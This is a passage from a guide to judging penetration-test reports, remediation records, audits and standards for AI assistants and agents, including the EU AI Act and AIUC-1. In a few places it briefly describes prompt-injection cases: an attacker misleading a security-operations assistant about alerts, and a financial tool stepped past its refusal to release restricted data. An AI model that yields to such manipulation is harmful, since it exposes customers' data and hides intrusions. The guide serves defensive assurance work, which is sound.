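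The dates in a remediation record are better evidence of timely repairs than managers' impressions. In the survey that accompanied Cobalt's 2026 data, 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners. An assessor who interviews only the head of security could therefore be misled.

### Accepting a risk

Some findings stay open because the organisation decides not to fix them. According to Cobalt, many companies accept the risk of unresolved AI flaws in practice, through "conscious or unconscious tradeoffs" between security and speed. Cobalt counts these findings as unresolved, so its low resolution rates reflect both deliberate decisions and neglect. A remediation record can distinguish the two if someone signed off on the accepted risks.

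For F-07, a useful risk acceptance would record that an adaptive attacker still misleads the assistant about 12 times in 100, that the assistant can't close tickets, and that analysts see the original alert. It would also explain why no further fix was made, perhaps because every stronger filter the vendor tried held back too many genuine alerts. It would expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the model, the prompt or the permissions changed. The assessor can then test whether these conditions still hold. If the analysts' screen no longer shows the original alert, for example, the acceptance relies on a safeguard that is no longer in place.

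The person who signs must also be entitled to accept the risk. If the assistant hides an intrusion, the harm falls mostly on the customer whose network was breached, and the vendor's head of security can't accept that risk on the customer's behalf. Customers should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks along with the list of fixes. The vendor may reasonably withhold the attack text but has no good reason to withhold the 12 in 100 figure.

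### How a record can mislead

A record can contain nothing false and still mislead, most simply when the vendor closes the ticket because the original attack text has stopped working. The vendor of the security-operations assistant could have done this on 12 March, with 100 clean runs attached. In one of Cobalt's cases, a financial-analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data, but a tester got the data by leading the tool through intermediate steps. A retest that used only the direct request would have passed before anyone had fixed anything. The assessor should check that the retest includes new attacks and names who wrote them.

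A vendor can also improve its figures by relabelling findings. Suppose it has ten high-risk findings and has fixed four, a rate of 40%. If it downgrades three of the open ones to medium, it has fixed four of seven, or 57%, without fixing anything more. A vendor could also benefit from relabelling the five outcomes that Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish, because the label affects what has to happen next. They think a confirmed penetration requires the organisation to treat the risk, while a behavioural susceptibility may need only monitoring, more tests or a narrower role for the model. A failure with no attacker behind it may go to the model quality team, and so disappear from the security record.

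Some downgrades are justified. Once the assistant can't close tickets, F-07 is less dangerous, and a lower rating, recorded with the date and the reason, would be accurate. An assessor can find unjustified downgrades by comparing the ratings in the testers' original report with those in the current record and asking for the evidence behind each difference. A downgrade is more credible if it follows a change to the system than if it is made as a deadline approaches.

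Test results can also go out of date when the system changes. If the vendor's supplier replaces the model in May, the entry for F-07 may still show the March retest result of 12 in 100, when the current figure could be 2 or 40. The model's name doesn't reliably show whether this has happened. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The card also has a dated list of corrections, including a 22 September revision of Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured test. A remediation record needs the same kind of list, so that a customer who relied on an earlier number can see that it changed and why.

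To check for stale results, an assessor can compare the versions in the retest field with those in the live system's logs on the day of the assessment. If the model or the prompt has changed, the vendor has to measure the 12 in 100 rate again. The block on closing tickets doesn't depend on the model or the prompt, so it should still work with a new model, but the assessor still has to confirm that nobody has restored the assistant's permission to close tickets.

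## How audits, certificates and laws use test results

A remediation record shows how a vendor handled individual flaws. Customers also rely on audits, in which an outsider checks the vendor's claims against its records. Standards and laws set out what vendors have to test, and most leave the vendor a lot of choice.

### How an auditor tests a control

An auditor starts with a claim that records could disprove. Suppose the vendor of the mail assistant claims that from January through June, the assistant sent nothing outside a customer's company without an employee's approval. The population is every case the claim covers, here all 40,000 messages the assistant sent outside in that period. The auditor takes a sample of these messages, checks whether an employee approved each one, and lists the exceptions, which are cases where the control did not work as claimed.

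The auditor should sample from the mail server's log of outgoing messages and trace each sampled message back to its approval. Sampling from the approval log would miss any message that bypassed the approval step, because that log contains only messages that went through it.

Auditors commonly check between 25 and 60 cases of a control that runs many times a day. If all 25 sampled messages have an approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of the 40,000 went out without one. That limit falls to about 5% if 60 messages are sampled and all have approvals, and rises to about 18% if one of 25 lacks an approval. Samples of this size can detect widespread carelessness, but they are nearly useless for finding a single successful attack, because one stolen message among 40,000 has a 0.06% chance of being among the 25. Where both logs are electronic, a program can match all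 40,000 messages to their approvals, and the auditor should ask for that.

The cause of an exception can matter more than the number of exceptions. If a software release on 14 April switched off the approval step for two hours, the auditor has to look at every message from those two hours.

The log also has to show who acted. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) reviewed 100 AI agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* and warn that many agents work under their user's identity. The log then records an attacker's action as the user's, and an approval that the agent triggered could look like a human decision.

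When ordinary code enforces a control, auditors can test each type of case once and then check the change history to confirm that nobody altered the code during the audit period. This doesn't work for a filter built on a model, since the same message may get through on one run and not on the next.

### One report and a series of reports

A single penetration test report is mainly evidence of design effectiveness. To judge operating effectiveness, the assessor needs results from several tests, records of the repairs that followed, and logs from the periods between tests.

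The table shows an invented year of quarterly tests.

| Test | New serious findings | Old findings that worked again | Serious findings fixed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| June | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| September | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| December | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

September was the vendor's worst quarter because two old flaws had come back and repairs had fallen behind. A customer who saw only the number of new findings would think it was the best. Something probably went wrong with how the vendor approved changes that summer, and a customer could see this only by comparing results across quarters.

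Testing can also be the control that an auditor checks. Many vendors list "we commission a penetration test every year" among their controls. The auditor asks for the report, confirms that it exists and has the right date, and records no exceptions. The control has operated as described, even if the report lists many vulnerabilities in the product. Customers can easily mistake this result for a finding that the product is secure.

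The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for AI applications tell assessors to look for red-team or penetration-test records from independent specialists and to confirm that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months. The Alliance's guidelines for companies that use AI also tell assessors to check that somebody tracks audit findings, closes them and documents the correction.

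### What the standards require

The table covers seven standards that a vendor might cite. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of controls, written mainly for US federal agencies. PCI DSS applies to companies that handle payment cards. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a service company's controls. Of the two ISO/IEC standards, one covers how an organisation manages information security and the other covers how it manages AI. EN 304 223 is a security baseline for AI systems from ETSI, a European standards body. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents.

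| Standard | What to test, and how often | Who tests | What happens to findings | AI-specific attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, control CA-8 | Systems the organisation chooses, as often as it chooses | Staff or outsiders; an optional addition requires an independent team | A plan with milestones, under control CA-5 | Permitted |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirement 11.4 | Systems that handle card data or affect its security, every 12 months and after significant changes | Qualified staff or outsiders, independent of those who run the system | Correction according to risk, then a repeat test | Permitted |
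| SOC 2 | Whatever controls the company describes; no compulsory penetration test | The company's choice | Timely reports to those who must correct them | Permitted |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Security of software during development, if the company declares that control applicable; no fixed interval | The company's choice | Corrective action | Permitted |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI systems, against criteria the company documents | The company's choice | Corrective action | Permitted |
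| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems before release and deployment, and again after major updates | Developers and operators; independent testers recommended | Developers should share them with operators | Security tests of the AI required, particular attacks not prescribed |
| AIUC-1 | The agent's resistance to attack and its harmful outputs, every three months | Third parties | The vendor closes gaps before the audit | Required |

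NIST's penetration testing control, CA-8, lets each organisation decide which systems to test and how often. An agency could choose to test only its public website every three years and still comply. NIST's standard set of controls includes CA-8 only for high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe harm.

SP 800-53, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 do not require a prompt-injection test, and a vendor can comply even if its testers never test the model. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) concludes that these frameworks fail almost entirely for applications built on language models. That goes a little too far, because CA-8, the penetration-testing control in SP 800-53, does not prevent testers from attacking the model, and NIST calls penetration testing especially important when an organisation moves to newer technology.

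NIST is writing additions for AI, which it calls overlays. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for systems that make predictions, such as software that screens job applicants. The outline lists CA-8 and a matching control for developers only as proposed inclusions. NIST planned to release a public draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (renamed on 20 October after an executive order), still listed only a concept paper and that outline. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, so the vendor of the mail assistant can't yet claim to follow a finished NIST overlay.

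PCI DSS has the strictest rule on repairs, requiring companies to correct exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to verify the correction. This works well for SQL injection flaws. For prompt injection, a vendor could meet the rule as worded by replaying the original attack text. The security-operations assistant passed that kind of retest, but an adaptive attacker then misled it again.

The criteria behind SOC 2 reports include penetration testing only as an example of how a company might evaluate its controls. A type 2 report contains a table of each control, how the auditor tested it and any exceptions. The auditor's overall opinion can be favourable despite several exceptions, so the table deserves more attention than the opinion.

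Lists that match one standard to another can make a standard's requirements look stronger than they are. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* pairs NIST's control with control A.8.34 in ISO 27001. But A.8.34 is about planning audit tests so they don't disrupt live systems, so a vendor can meet it without commissioning a penetration test.

A certificate for ISO 42001, an AI standard, shows that a company has a process for managing AI risks, including documented ways of testing its systems. It doesn't show that a particular agent resists attack. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, makes this distinction when it promotes AIUC-1, which adds technical tests of the agent to the documents.

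Adopting EN 304 223 is voluntary, but anyone who claims to follow it must test the security of their AI systems. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. Some other schemes also mention AI attacks. For example, HITRUST, a certification body best known in US health care, lists AI red teaming among the topics in its AI security certification.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has the most demanding testing requirements of the seven standards. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must have third parties test at least every three months for harmful outputs and for answers outside the agent's intended scope. The standard's security requirements also include an adversarial testing programme. LRQA, a certification body, reports that certified companies put their agents through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

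When test results include a large number of attacks, the customer should ask how many distinct techniques the testers used and whether they revised their attacks after each failure.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, while firms such as BSI audit the vendor's policies and operational controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps the vendor close gaps before testing the agent. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes a further criticism, that the certifier is also the insurer.

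Insuring agents could make AIUC a stricter tester, because it loses money when an agent it covers fails. It has no such incentive for certified agents that it doesn't insure. Helping vendors close gaps is harder to defend, because NIST's definition of an independent assessor excludes anyone who assesses their own work, and a tester who advised on a filter before testing it comes close to doing that. The vendor also decides which agent to submit, so a certificate for its customer-service agent is no evidence about its mail assistant.

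### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants, like the recruiter's CV-scoring model, but would not normally include an email assistant. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Their cybersecurity measures must, where appropriate, address poisoned training data, tampered components, altered inputs that cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

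"Robustness" can mean different things in the Act and in a test report. Machine-learning researchers use the word for resistance to altered images. In Article 15, it mostly concerns errors and faults, and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A provider that reports good results on blurry scans has addressed robustness but not cybersecurity.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require a penetration test or set a maximum attack success rate. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. Their technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports. For recruitment software and most other high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers may assess their own compliance without an outside body. An assessor should therefore ask to see the threshold and the date the provider recorded it.

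The Act originally applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers that cite Article 15 today are therefore mostly describing their preparations to comply.

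Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The testers may be the developer's own staff. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under it since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before it took effect.

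The duty under Article 55 falls on the company that makes the model. The vendor of the mail assistant can truthfully write that its model's developer complies with Article 55. But the testing that Article 55 requires covers large-scale dangers, such as help with serious attacks on infrastructure. It doesn't show whether a stranger's email can make the assistant forward mail.

### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

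In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that the companies building the most capable models give auditors controlled access to models, training processes, internal records and staff. They cite penetration testers as a precedent, because companies already show these testers sensitive information under similar terms. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, since a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the organisation.

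One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much an auditor has verified and how much the auditor took on trust. At level 1, described as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At level 2, they get more access to private information and examine the company more broadly. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

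The idea is useful for smaller vendors too. Two firms may attack the mail assistant equally hard, but one accepts the vendor's word that the test copy matches the live product, while the other reads the live settings itself. Even if both report the same success rate, the second firm's report is better evidence. A report should list what the testers took on trust, because the result could be misleading if any of those assumptions are wrong.

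### How the AI Risk Quadrant scored 100 agents

Neelou and colleagues published the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) in June 2026. It reports that 83% of claimed defences in 100 agents are "not publicly verifiable". Adversa AI, a company that sells security for AI agents, leads the project, with contributors and reviewers from other organisations.

No one attacked the agents for this review. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated pipeline of AI models collected public documents on each agent, wrote a profile, calculated the scores and checked them. People reviewed the results that the pipeline flagged and approved the final set. Each agent could earn up to three points for each of five kinds of defence, such as filters on incoming content or limits on where the agent runs, and the evidence capped the points:

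- three, if there was public research, code that anyone can inspect, or supporting certification,
- two, if the vendor had documented the control in technical detail,
- one, if the reviewers could only infer the control from the agent's design, and
- none without evidence.

The 83% is the share of these points that had no public evidence behind them, not the share of agents without defences or of defences that failed a test. Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that independent verification means evidence from public sources, not confidential vendor documents. So if a vendor showed customers the report of an excellent penetration test under a confidentiality agreement, its defences would still count among the 83%. The figure is good evidence that buyers can't check most defences from public material, but very weak evidence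 about how well the defences work.

The scoring rules are also hard to apply consistently. Adversa AI allows two points for a control the vendor has documented, but elsewhere says closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls can't score more than one point.

The overall AIRQ score needs even more care because it rises with the damage a hijacked agent could do. Neelou and colleagues designed it this way to reward powerful agents that have good defences. When an agent has seven defence points, which they consider adequate, its AIRQ score equals its damage score. An agent that could do little harm (2 out of 10) then scores 2, which is labelled critical risk. An equally well-defended agent that could do great harm (8 out of 10) scores 8, which is labelled minimal risk. A customer looking for the safer product would do better to compare the separate scores.

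Neelou and colleagues also found almost no correlation between vendors' certificates and four of the five kinds of defence. They conclude that buyers should not treat a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence of an agent's defences. That advice is sensible for SOC 2, because the auditor may never have looked at the agent. The low correlation is weaker support for the advice, because the defence scores partly measure how much a vendor publishes, and private test reports don't raise a certified vendor's score.

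Their most useful advice to buyers is to ask for proof that a control blocks attacks, and to count it as a failure when a filter flags an attack but lets it through. They also recommend scoring each product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up. AIRQ scores cover only the default settings, and the same platform can score very differently once a customer adds connections or turns on protections.

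### Who pays, and what the customer gets to read

In most of these arrangements, the vendor picks the testing firm, agrees the scope with it and pays for the test. A firm that reports too many serious flaws may worry about losing next year's contract. Outright dishonesty is probably rarer than subtler effects, such as a shorter test or a scope that leaves out a feature people are worried about.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. They also propose other ways of paying auditors and a body that audits the auditors. These proposals don't help a customer who is buying a mail assistant now, but a large customer can pay for its own test, or several can share the cost of one and choose the firm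 together.

Scope matters even when the tester is honest. An ISO certificate states which parts of the organisation it covers, such as a head office and its data centre. If the mail assistant runs elsewhere, the certificate does not apply to it.

Vendors often send a summary letter in place of the full test report. The letter names the testing firm, gives the test dates and states that the vendor has fixed all critical findings. It usually leaves out the number of attempts, the untested features and any findings downgraded from critical to high. Certification schemes also have short versions of their reports. A PCI attestation is much shorter than the assessor's full report, and a SOC 3 report, which companies can publish freely, omits the auditor's individual tests and their results.

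Vendors have good reason to keep the full report private, because it may contain working attacks, some against flaws that are not yet fixed. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted versions for outsiders while boards, and in some cases regulators, see the full report. The vendor of the mail assistant could remove the attack texts and leave the scope, the versions, the counts and the accepted risks. It could also let the customer's security staff read the full report on a screen without taking a copy. If a vendor refuses both, the letter shows little more than that a test took place.

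### When results expire, and what continuous testing costs

A yearly test of an AI application can be out of date for most of the year. If the vendor changes its model every eleven weeks, it will run the tested version for about a fifth of the time between tests. A type 2 audit report has the same problem because it covers a period that has already ended, during which the vendor may have used two or three models.

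Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. For the mail assistant, an attack success rate would lapse when the model, system prompt or tools changed, while the result of a direct test of the approval step's code would lapse only if someone edited that code.

Existing standards have weaker versions of this rule. Under EN 304 223, developers must treat a major update as a new version and test it again. PCI DSS calls for a new test after a significant change. Its examples include changes to outside services that support the card-data systems, so a supplier replacing a rented model could well count. A vendor could still classify a rewritten system prompt as a minor edit, because the rules apply only to "major" or "significant" changes. The assessor should ask for the vendor's written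 definition and compare it with the change log.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) that red-teaming should repeat in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application. They describe manual red-teaming as too slow and expensive to repeat often.

The computing cost of automated tests can be modest. Suppose the vendor of the mail assistant runs 120 scenarios ten times each every night, at ten cents a run. That costs $120 a night, or about $44,000 a year, slightly more than the $40,000 it would cost to hire two testers for two weeks at $2,000 a day each. With that many runs, the vendor has a good chance of noticing within a night or two if a new model raises the attack success rate from 1% to 5%.

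Staff time may cost more than the computing. If an automated judge wrongly flags 2% of the 1,200 runs, someone has to read 24 false alarms every morning, which takes four hours at ten minutes each. If staff also investigate every night whose result differs from the baseline at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone will cause about 18 investigations a year. Checks in ordinary code, such as searching outgoing mail for a planted account number, avoid most of the false alarms.

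Nightly tests also tend to replay stored attacks, so a year of perfect scores may show only that the attacks are out of date. NIST accepts that different controls need monitoring at different intervals, which seems a sensible way to spend a limited budget. The vendor can test permission checks after every software change, replay stored attacks every night, and run an adaptive attacker before each change of model or prompt. Skilled testers are best saved for new features and at least one thorough test a year.

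### Questions to put to a test report

The table puts the version question first because assessors rarely have time to check everything, and a version mismatch can make the rest of the report irrelevant.

| Question | An answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| Which versions of the model, prompt, tools and permissions did the testers attack, and do customers use the same ones today? | The report names only a model family, or nobody has checked the live system |
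| Which features, attackers and settings did the test leave out? | "None", or the feature the customer is buying |
| What counted as a failure, and who decided this before the test? | The vendor wrote the criteria after seeing the results |
| How many distinct attacks and scenarios were there, and how many attempts at each? | A percentage without counts |
| Could the attackers revise their attacks, and could the same attackers beat a system known to be weak? | A stored list that the developers had already seen |
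| What did the testers take on the vendor's word? | They never saw the live settings |
| Who chose and paid the testers, and did they help build or repair the defences? | The same people advised on the filter and then tested it |
| What happened to each finding, and who wrote the attacks for the retest? | "All resolved", with no dates or retest results |
| Which risks did the vendor accept, and which of them fall on the customer? | The vendor keeps no list |
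| What change would make these results invalid, and who would tell the customer? | "The report is valid for one year" |
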